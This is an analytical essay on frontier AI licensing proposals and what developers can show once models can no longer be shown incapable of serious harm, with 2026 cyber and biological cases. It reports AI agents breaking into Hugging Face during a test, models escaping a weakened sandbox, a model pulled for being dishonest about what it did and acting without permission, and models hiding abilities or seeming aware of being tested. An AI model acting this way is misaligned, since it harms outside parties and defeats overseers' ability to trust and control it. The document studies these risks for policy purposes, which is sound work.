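# What frontier AI licensing proposals say about models that can no longer be shown to be harmless by incapacity

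## Licences, inability evidence and the question asked of each proposal

A frontier AI licence is an official permission that a developer must hold before it trains, deploys or sells one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, senators, AI developers, researchers and campaign groups have proposed such licences. Some proposals use the term "permit" or "pre-approval" instead. The proposals differ over which models need a licence, what an applicant must prove, and what happens when the proof is inconclusive.

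Inability evidence means test results, and the argument built on them, showing that a model is too weak to cause a given serious harm, even if somebody misuses it or its own aims go wrong. Such weakness is the easiest thing for an applicant to prove. If tests show that a model cannot help anyone break into a power grid, nobody has to assess how good its filters are or whether it would behave safely. Applicants can no longer use this evidence once a model clearly can cause the harm, which happened for some harms in 2026.

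### What a licence does

A licence makes an activity unlawful until an official approves it, and lawful afterwards for as long as the developer keeps to the conditions. Registration and mandatory testing are milder. A registration rule requires the developer to tell the government that a model exists, and perhaps how much computing went into it, but the developer may then carry on. A mandatory testing rule requires the developer to run certain tests and perhaps hand over the results, but no official has to approve them, so a developer that finds something alarming has still complied. A ban is harsher than a licence because the developer cannot apply for permission.

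Whatever a statute calls its scheme, it is a licensing scheme if the agency can refuse applicants and a registration scheme if the agency must accept anyone who fills in the form.

Licence conditions are of two kinds. A process condition requires the developer to have or do something whatever the tests find, such as paying outside experts to attack the model before release. An outcome condition requires the model itself to meet a standard, such as failing to break into the test network. A developer whose model breaks into the test network every time can still meet the process condition, but not the outcome condition.

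The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, for example "the developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1%" rather than "the agency must show that it is above". The default rule settles what happens when nobody can prove the point, for example "if the agency has not decided within ninety days, the developer may release". The two usually favour the same side, but a law could place a heavy burden on the developer and still include the ninety-day rule. A slow or understaffed agency would then let through models whose developers had proved nothing.

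### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Engineers in other dangerous industries put this kind of evidence into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on applying them to AI. The paper quotes a definition that covers safety "for a given application in a given operating environment", so a case made for one use of a system does not show that it is safe for another.

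*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make in a safety case into four categories, and illustrates them with ways someone might establish that a robber will not steal a diamond.

- Inability: the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so it does not matter whether anyone locks the door.
- Control: the robber could steal the diamond if he were free, but he is in jail.
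- Trustworthiness: the robber is free and able, and he is so committed to the law that he will not do it.
- Deference: the owner hires a security firm and takes its manager's word that the diamond is safe. In the AI case the manager is another AI system, one whose judgement is at least as reliable as that of human evaluators.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved. They gave tests for dangerous capabilities their top mark for confidence but their lowest mark for scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. Control scored better on scalability. They thought trustworthiness would probably need fundamental research advances before anyone could argue it well for advanced systems. Deference was even further off, since the AI systems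 of 2024 fell far short of the credibility it needs.

Developers and regulators mostly use "safeguards" to mean the measures that control arguments rely on: access limits, refusals, monitoring and containment. Refusals are hard to classify, because a refusal trained into the model is part of its behaviour, while a filter placed around the model is not. "Safeguard evidence" covers both kinds, as long as the claim is that measures keep a capable model from causing harm. "Trustworthiness evidence" supports the claim that the model would not cause the harm even without those measures.

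### One cyber example

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a developer would have to argue about hacking. It bases the argument on inability because this "offers the simplest and best understood argument", and notes that developers at the time relied on inability, openly or tacitly, for most of their assurance.

Goemans and colleagues give an example of a harm that specifies an attacker, a method and a target: a technically minded person with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest harmful scenarios of this sort, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It cannot test on a real power company, so it picks proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, where the player must break into a deliberately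 flawed program. It then measures how the model does, alone or with people using it. If the non-expert with the model still performs below the next tier of attacker, which they call a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that this route adds no unacceptable risk.

A regulator who receives this argument mainly has to check whether the tasks resemble the harm and whether the developer tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. The regulator can ignore who the users are and whether the filters hold. The conclusion holds even if the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, provided there is enough margin for what outsiders might add later.

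In a control argument about the same hacker, the model can now do the job, so the developer must show that the measures around it will stop this person and everyone else who tries, including people who try things the developer's own testers did not think of. The developer must also show that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the measures. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer must show that the model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in circumstances no tester has sampled. Either argument may be sound, but both are far harder for an official to judge than an inability argument.

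### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

Inability arguments are simple, but a model's failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence than its success, which more or less settles whether it can do the task. Clymer and colleagues list several explanations for failure other than weakness. The testers may have prompted the model badly, scaffolding (other software wrapped around the model) may raise its performance later, or a more advanced model might hide its ability on purpose. They propose fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of people doing the task, and seeing whether it still fails, though they add that nobody understands well when this works. They also want a margin of safety, such as failure on much easier versions of the task. Their example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a weak model from years earlier.

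Figures from October 2026 show how much a test result can depend on the tester's access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports tests of one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on ten multistage hacking challenges with five attempts at each. With ordinary access, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the access Anthropic gives to vetted defenders, four attempts succeeded. With the access it gives to vetted professional attackers, who test systems with their owners' permission, 34 succeeded. Fifty failures recorded by a tester with an ordinary account would therefore be good evidence that the safeguards work, but wouldn't show what the model can do.

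A passed test is imperfect evidence of a capability, because the model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, and that OpenAI, concerned about contamination, then built a second set from 20 newer flaws. Test scores are still easier to dispute than a working attack on a previously unknown flaw.

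### Where inability evidence has run out

Astra produced attacks of that kind. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules on dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it announced that Astra had. A model is at this level if, without a person guiding it, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. It also found two unknown flaws while being tested on the second benchmark, and OpenAI was reporting them to the software's maintainers.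 According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI had never before placed a model at this level.

OpenAI made this finding about its own product under its own rules, and a company has reasons to advertise strength as well as to hide danger. Still, the designation delayed the release by weeks and restricted it, and other people can check exploit chains. For this harm, Astra is a clearly capable model, meaning one that has been shown to have the dangerous capability, so OpenAI can no longer offer inability evidence.

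The position on biological and chemical weapons is more mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having what the company calls CB-1 capabilities, which relate to making existing weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Inability evidence therefore remains only for novel weapons, the greater harm, and it is weaker than a failed test would be. Anthropic bases the CB-2 finding on weaknesses that limit how far the model can substitute for scarce experts. MCNAIR, which reviewed the same finding for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 using public evidence, noted that the finding depended on labour-intensive evaluations and knew of no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026.

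The finding held again for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, but by a smaller margin. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, though no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below the threshold but complained that Anthropic had not stated what higher number would have put it above. The complaint is fair, and it matters more for a licence than for a company's own policy, because an applicant and an agency cannot argue about a threshold that neither has written down.

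Whether a model counts as capable therefore depends on where a law sets its threshold. Anthropic saw "no indication" that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities, which is more reassuring than OpenAI's account of Astra, but Opus 5.5 still finished 34 of 50 multistage operations once the blocks were off. The 2024 template's threshold is raising a novice to the level of an apprentice, and by that standard it would be very hard to argue that either company's model is incapable.

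The burden of proof matters here as well. Astra may hardly have changed between the "cannot rule out" statement in August and the "meets the threshold" statement in September. If the developer must prove inability, the August statement is already enough to defeat the application, but if the government must prove danger, only the September statement would be enough, and the government would first have to obtain the evidence. The burden of proof also matters for Anthropic's phrase about "treating" Opus 5.5 as CB-1, since a developer can treat a model as dangerous out of caution without having shown that it is.

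The abilities that make these models dangerous also make them useful to defenders, so refusing to license them isn't the obvious response. Help Net Security reports that partners in an Anthropic programme used the company's Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. A scheme that refused every clearly capable model would block this use along with attacks, unless it could tell the two apart.

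### What developers offer instead

Both companies released their models anyway and offered other evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model at the High level, one below Critical, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, the same duty also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. This is an outcome condition in form, but OpenAI writes the standard, runs the tests and decides whether the standard has been met.

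The safeguard evidence for Astra consisted of refusals, automatic filters, monitoring and restricted access, with the most advanced cyber functions going first to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's set of attempts to talk the model into forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves about one request in twelve to the other safeguards. The refusal rate alone is not enough to judge whether the protection is adequate, because that also depends on what the other safeguards catch and how many people try. A licensing agency would have to decide what figure would be enough.

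A licence that depends on safeguards or access limits has to attach to the product and its customers, whereas one that depends on inability could attach to the model. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two describes Fable as the version for general use, with additional safeguards in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. An inability test would give both products the same result, but a control argument may succeed for one and fail for the other.

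The evidence on trustworthiness is newer. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. OpenAI later built a trial from the hardest tasks in that test, with tempting targets planted in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, went for those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a similar but larger test by Anthropic, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed environment for running a model). The model could solve most of them only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

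There are two reasons to be careful with these striking numbers. The first is that Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may or may not behave well otherwise. The second is that good behaviour does not necessarily carry over to the next version. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes at length a *Wall Street Journal* report describing a model that was not always honest about what it had done and that pushed ahead without asking permission. If trustworthiness can fall between one version and the next within a month, a licence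 that rests on it has to be renewed for every version.

Developers have begun to combine such pieces into full safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend, and these include several of the four categories. One claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is close to an inability argument. Another, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, is a trustworthiness argument. In others, Anthropic argues that its measures would probably limit the harm if the models did misbehave. The report also has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", a small first step towards deference.

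On 28 September OpenAI followed with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover training the model to behave, containing it, and monitoring it. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that a colleague from another team writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, the training team must reply, and any one of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if staff leave a priority alert unanswered for too long.

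That is stricter on paper than some licensing regimes, but it is a company's promise about its own conduct. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, whether inside the company or to the public. Most licensing proposals put a lot of weight on deployment.

OpenAI has since described its approach to the later stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). The company says it depends on containment and monitoring during training "because we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that alignment and system-level controls matter more as a model reaches more people. It also concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that sandboxing alone is not enough. Together, these statements mean that the developer with the most openly dangerous model regards no single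 kind of replacement evidence as sufficient.

Outside assessors are starting to check some of OpenAI's safety claims. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect any reasoning behind such subversion. Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Assessors like Apollo can embarrass a developer, but only an authority with the power to license could stop the developer from going ahead.

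### The reading test

Four questions, put to the text of each proposal, bring out how it would deal with a model like Astra.

1. What triggers the licence? It may be a compute threshold, a limit on the arithmetic operations used in training (counted in FLOP) above which the rule applies. It may be a capability, or the act of releasing or selling the model. A compute threshold brings in weak and strong models alike. A capability trigger brings in exactly the models that have lost their inability evidence, and so a text with such a trigger and no rule for them has a hole at its centre.
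2. What conditions must the applicant meet? These may be process conditions, outcome conditions or both.
3. Does a test result bind anyone? A bad result might oblige the agency to refuse or the developer to hold the model back. It might also be one item in a file that an official is free to weigh as they like, or go no further than a published report.
4. What does the text provide for a clearly capable model?

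The last question has four possible answers. A proposal may rule out a licence for such a model. It may allow one if other evidence, about safeguards or trustworthiness, is good enough. It may leave a regulator to write the standard later. Or it may not address the question. One proposal can give different answers for different harms, for instance by ruling out a licence for a model that can help build biological weapons but leaving the standard for hacking to the regulator.

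A requirement that a model be "safe", with no further detail, counts as delegation if the text gives some body the power to define the word, and as silence otherwise. A duty to maintain safeguards counts as other evidence only if the licence depends on whether they work. If the developer only has to have them, the duty is a process condition, which a model with useless safeguards would meet.

Clymer and colleagues quote a 2024 California bill under which developers were to make a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". That phrase is enough to settle the case of a weak model. A clearly capable model cannot receive the determination, and the phrase alone does not settle whether the developer must then withhold the model or may proceed by another route. The answer depends on the bill's other clauses or, if they do not address the question, on the default rule.

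## The licensing agency that developers described to the Senate in 2023

OpenAI, which would have needed a licence itself, made one of the first public requests for frontier AI licensing. On 16 May 2023, two months after the company released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He opened by suggesting that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, later drafted their own licensing framework.

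Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI with nuclear power, where a plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman replied. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry, also wanted an agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not want one. She thought the law should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Graham asked whether such tools should need a licence, she said only "some of them, potentially, yes".

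### Altman's answer to Senator Kennedy

The most detailed description of the agency came when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. He told them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use the technology to kill everyone. Altman's answer had three parts:

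1. A new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can take the licence away, and ensures that developers comply with safety standards.
2. Safety standards built on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Altman's example was a test of whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", which means copying itself and getting the copy out of its developer's computers. He wanted "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed".
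3. Independent audits, by experts from outside the company and the agency, who could say whether the model met the stated thresholds and "percentages of performance on question X or Y".

The licence in the first part covers an "effort", while the tests in the second part apply to a model, so a developer could hold a valid licence and still have a model it may not deploy. Altman tied withdrawal of the licence to safety standards, so a developer that found a dangerous capability, reported it and kept the model in the laboratory would seem to have done nothing to lose its licence.

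Altman told Hawley later in the hearing that models should have to meet safety standards before training as well. An untrained model cannot be tested, so he may have meant that results from one model should determine whether the developer trains the next. He said that OpenAI had seen nothing that would make it stop training its next model, but added, "that may happen".

### Why the tests amount to an inability standard

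Altman's example is a test of whether a model *can* copy itself out, so to pass, the developer has to provide inability evidence, showing that the model cannot. A model that could escape but reliably chose not to would fail, however good the trustworthiness evidence about its behaviour.

The wording is less clear about containment. Whether a model can escape depends partly on the security around it, so the testers would have to decide what security to use during the test. If they used the developer's real security, a strong model could pass because it was well contained. Testing against a weak mock-up would tell them more about the model but less about the danger in practice. Altman did not discuss this, which is unsurprising in a spoken answer to a general question.

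The third part of his answer, on percentages, raises a further problem. If auditors find that a model succeeds at copying itself out in 1% of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% after 300 attempts. A pass mark of 99% would therefore not establish inability in any useful sense for a model that runs thousands of times a day. The standard would need to require a success rate very close to zero, and testers would have to run a great many trials to confirm it.

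This standard placed little burden on developers in 2023. Altman described the systems of the time as "still relatively weak and deeply imperfect", and he told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for future capabilities rather than existing ones. He expected the scheme to matter as developers approached artificial general intelligence. Developers would therefore have had to provide evidence of inability for the models least likely to allow it.

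Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how a law should define what it covers. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, although the government would have to adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred to require a licence for any model with certain capabilities. Pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to influence people's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

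A model would need a licence if it had dangerous capabilities, and would then have to pass tests showing that it lacked dangerous capabilities. If the same capabilities counted in both cases, the agency would have to reject every application. The scheme works if the threshold for failing the tests is higher than the threshold for needing a licence, or if the tests cover different capabilities from those that trigger the licence requirement. Altman, who said he was "just opining", did not choose between these options. OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, but neither rules out release.

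### What happens to a model that fails

Altman did not explicitly say that the agency would refuse a model, but this follows from his description of tests that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed". He did not say whether a developer whose model failed could retrain it and try again, sell it only to vetted customers, or keep using it inside the company. Internal use matters because the tests would apply to deployment "into the world". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, which a rule about deployment would not have covered.

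Altman was firmest when Ossoff asked whether the law should make some capabilities "forbidden in potential", so that nobody could deploy code capable of a given act, or forbid only the act itself. Altman answered "Yes" to the first, then said he wanted "limits on what a deployed model is capable of" as well as on what it does.

This sounds like a ban on releasing clearly capable models, though the word "deployed" allows a less strict reading. A model that customers reach through filters can do less for them than the same model without filters, as the hacking tests of Claude Opus 5.5 showed. Opus 5.5 passes if "what a deployed model is capable of" means the product that most customers get, but fails if it means the model without filters. The hearing did not settle which meaning applies, and the outcome of a strong model's license application depends on it.

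Altman's written answers lean towards the gentler reading. Kennedy followed up by asking for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before deployment, which was close to Altman's own phrase. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, dated 22 June, gave him no such list. He sent the committee the GPT-4 System Card, which describes how OpenAI had looked for dangerous capabilities in that model, and explained how OpenAI then decided what to release:

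- A completely new model went through extensive testing, and a small change to an existing one went through only some of the tests.
- A safety board reviewed models likely to have much greater and more novel capabilities than earlier ones.
- OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category.
- At other times it used broader judgement, asking whether its understanding of the risks had settled and whether its mitigations were "sufficient to address the identified risks".

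The last two items are safeguard evidence. Under this process, a model with a dangerous capability could go on sale if it refused often enough, or if OpenAI thought the protections around it were adequate. The decision would then depend heavily on the refusal rate. GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% on forbidden hacking requests would meet a target of 90% but miss one of 95%, and the written answers contain no suggested target.

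A licensing standard need not follow OpenAI's internal process, but the written answers are weaker on licensing too. Altman supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licensees, he wrote, "could be required" to carry out risk assessments before deployment and to adopt state-of-the-art safeguards. A developer could meet these process conditions even if the best available safeguards were not good enough. The May proposal had required the model to pass tests, whereas the late June version required the licensee to do an assessment. Perhaps Altman did not intend a retreat, since the written answers also list the definition of a covered model among the "many open questions", but a law drafted from the June text would still be much softer.

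Altman did not say in either version whether a developer could release its model if the agency ran late or the auditors disagreed.

Marcus came closer to saying what the developer of a clearly capable model would have to show. He wanted a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives medicines before they go on sale. An applicant would have to "make a safety case and say why the benefits outweigh the harms", and qualified outside reviewers would decide whether the applicant had dealt with enough of the problems. His example was Auto-GPT, open-source software that let a language model use the internet and work with source code. He said that before something like that was released, an external agency should want reassurance that there would be no cybersecurity problems "or there are ways of addressing it".

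Those last words would let a capable model pass because of its safeguards, and the weighing of benefits would let defenders' use of a hacking model count in its favour. Marcus also wanted the agency to monitor products after release and have the power to recall them. The drawback is that he offered no pass mark. In the terms of the reading test, he accepts other evidence but leaves the reviewers to decide how much is enough.

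That relies heavily on the reviewers, and the subcommittee's leaders doubted that the government would find good ones. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would "run circles" around an agency without money and scientific expertise. Hawley said that firms usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them, and suggested letting injured people sue the developers instead. Both objections apply more strongly to Marcus's scheme than to a fixed test, because it is easier to sway an official on a judgement than on a published score.

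### Microsoft's blueprint and Amodei's testimony

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023), with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that the company wanted licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them. Microsoft also borrowed the banking rule that requires banks to know their customers, which is meant to stop money laundering. Under its version, AI developers would have to know their cloud, their customers and their content.

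These additions suit a clearly capable model better than Altman's tests do. If a regulator licenses the data centre as well as the model, it has some influence over where the model runs and how well the operator guards the weights. If the developer knows its customers, it can limit the dangerous functions to people it has checked. Both are safeguards around the model, of the kind a safety case based on control would cite.

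Smith was less definite about what an applicant would have to prove. On the launch day he agreed with Altman that the country needed an agency, which would define the class of powerful models. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* quotes him as wanting licences so that before deployment "the agency is informed of the testing". At a TechUK conference, according to City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety*, he said that a model would probably have to "pass some kind of safety review", as an aeroplane, a bus or a car does, and probably should get a licence. Informing an agency of tests is closer to registration than to licensing, which requires a review that a model can fail.

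Smith's comparison with vehicles suggests that a licence need not depend on a model being incapable of harm. Aircraft makers get certification by showing that a crash is unlikely when trained people fly and maintain the aircraft as intended, which is an argument about safeguards and conditions of use. By the same reasoning, a model able to write exploits could get a licence if the controls on it were good enough. Smith did not define "good enough" in either remark, so the agency would have to. In his Senate testimony that September (Smith, 2023), he backed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and its "risk-based approach for AI models and uses", which also leaves the standard to somebody else.

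Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July 2023. He recommended that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, with outside parties and the government's national security experts among the testers. He also wanted more public money for the science of testing, which he considered immature. On the reading test, his testing requirement is an outcome condition that binds the developer, since a model that does not pass stays off the market. However, "safety tests" is broader than Altman's "dangerous capability evaluations". Testers could test the filters as well as the model's knowledge, so a clearly capable model might still pass.

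Amodei also told the senators roughly when the question would become urgent. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to study how far models could help with a biological attack. The models of 2023 could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge, but unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that within two or three years models would supply all the missing pieces. Anthropic has since released models that it treats as having the lower of its two levels of chemical and biological capability. His 2023 testimony neither proposed nor ruled out releasing such models.

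### What the same developers asked for later

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 and told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous for American leadership. Two years earlier he had agreed that AI tools should need a licence, which is a form of such approval.

Altman had already raised the worry behind the new position at the 2023 hearing. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman replied that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also feared rules that OpenAI could afford and a smaller firm could not. In 2023 these were dangers for the agency's designers to avoid, but in 2025 the first had become a reason not to require approval at all. Without an approval requirement, the developer decides what to do with a clearly capable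 model. OpenAI had its own rules for that decision and could change them.

By September 2026 OpenAI was again asking for legislation. Reuters reported the request under the headline *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, eight days after the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. "Mandatory" and "national" describe who has to comply, but Congress could require every developer in the country to test its models without making release depend on the results. To settle whether a clearly capable model could be released, a mandatory rule would also have to specify what the tests must show or give an official the power to refuse release. Turning the "sufficiently minimized" standard in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework into law would require someone other than OpenAI to decide what is sufficient.

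Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. According to a summary by the news agency ANI, he proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Anthropic also published a policy framework for legislators in 2026.

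None of the three steps would let an authority refuse a developer permission. They rely less on a single decision before release, and more on watching development as it happens, than Amodei's own 2023 recommendation, which would have kept a model off the market until it passed. Evaluators inside a company could learn weeks before an outside agency that a model can no longer be shown to be incapable of harm, and slower progress would leave more time to test the safeguards. The essay's steps don't settle which safeguards would be enough, and under a voluntary commitment the developer still decides whether to release the model.

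## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 and their bill of 2025

In September 2023, four months after Altman's testimony, Blumenthal and Hawley, the two senators who had led that hearing, published a one-page "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act" through the Office of Senator Blumenthal. Its first heading is a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. At another hearing that month, Blumenthal called the page "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review*, 2023). Two years later, he and Hawley introduced a bill on the most advanced AI systems, but it contained no licensing requirement.

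### The licence in the 2023 framework

The framework covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with GPT-4 as the example, and companies that develop models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. They would have to register with the oversight body and, to get a licence, maintain four programmes: risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The framework names these programmes without describing them. In ordinary use, risk management means finding and reducing dangers, data governance means controlling what data goes into a system and who may use it, and incident reporting means telling the authorities when something goes wrong.

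All four are process conditions. Suppose a developer's testing programme discovers that its new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid. If the developer also maintains the other three programmes, it has met every condition for the licence. The framework has no rule about what the developer or the oversight body must do with the finding.

A strict regulator could read such a rule into the words "risk management" and refuse a licence on the ground that a company that discovers a danger of this size and sells the model anyway is not managing risk. This reading is reasonable, but the rest of the framework's paragraph gives it little support. It lets the oversight body audit applicants, cooperate with other enforcers such as state attorneys general, and report on the technology and its economic effects, but it does not include a power to set a safety standard for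 models.

The licence also seems to belong to the company, since the audits cover "companies seeking licenses" and models appear only as something companies register information about. A company could therefore keep the same licence while its models went from weak to clearly capable, as long as it maintained the four programmes.

The other headings mostly deal with harm after it has happened. Victims and the oversight body could take a company to court when its model violates civil rights or causes other legally recognised harm. Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's safety to users and the companies deploying it, and a public database would list significant incidents. Deployers in high-risk situations would need "safety brakes". The examples given are telling people when AI is making a decision about them and giving them a right to human review, rather than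 an emergency stop.

The senators wanted outright bans on some harms, including fake explicit images of real people and election interference, but these bans concern what people do with a model. The closest the senators came to limiting a model because of what it can do was their call for export controls, which would keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries but would not restrict customers inside the United States.

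The senators had heard Altman propose tests that a model "has to pass before it can be deployed". Their one-page outline, too short for a full safety standard, included testing but no requirement that a model pass.

### What CSET and the Center for AI Policy found missing

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre for security and emerging technology, responded that the government cannot properly license AI firms until it defines "the key elements of AI safety, responsibility, and harm" that the firms must mitigate before release. As a starting point, CSET suggested its work with the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms involving AI systems. The database would help with fake explicit images, because there are many examples of them, but it is less useful for kinds of catastrophe that have not happened yet. Dangerous-capability tests are mainly for such catastrophes.

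In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, supported the licensing regime and urged Congress to write it into law, with specific criteria for which systems need a licence. It thought the oversight body should adjust the thresholds over time, because algorithms become more efficient and the capability a developer gets from its computing matters as well as the amount of computing. It also proposed a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for demand forecasting or fraud detection. Applicants could use evidence of a model's inability to cause catastrophic harm to qualify for the fast track.

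For the models left in the queue, the group wanted the licensing body to examine three further subjects:

- Technical safeguards, including how effective they are and where they fall short.
- Information security, meaning what the developer plans to share, with whom, and how it prevents unauthorised access to the rest.
- Dangerous capabilities, with the developer supplying analyses of the model's skill at writing malware, designing biological weapons, replicating itself and deceiving people.

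These would let the framework deal with a clearly capable model. The capability analyses would identify it, and the other two subjects would provide evidence about safeguards to weigh against the danger. The group also wanted the body to understand a model's overall "controllability", which comes closer to trustworthiness. However, the group wrote that the body "should consider" the safeguards and did not propose a level at which the body must refuse a license.

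The group relied on liability for cases that the licence missed. It recommended strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness, when a model causes more than $100 million in tangible damage. A developer would then have to pay for a disaster even if it had properly maintained all four programmes, which gives it a reason to act on a bad test result. The incentive weakens for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

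### Which models and developers the 2025 bill covers

On 29 September 2025 Hawley introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), with Blumenthal as cosponsor. The bill omits the 2023 framework's independent oversight body and four programmes. It would instead set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program inside the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law.

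The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about twelve days.

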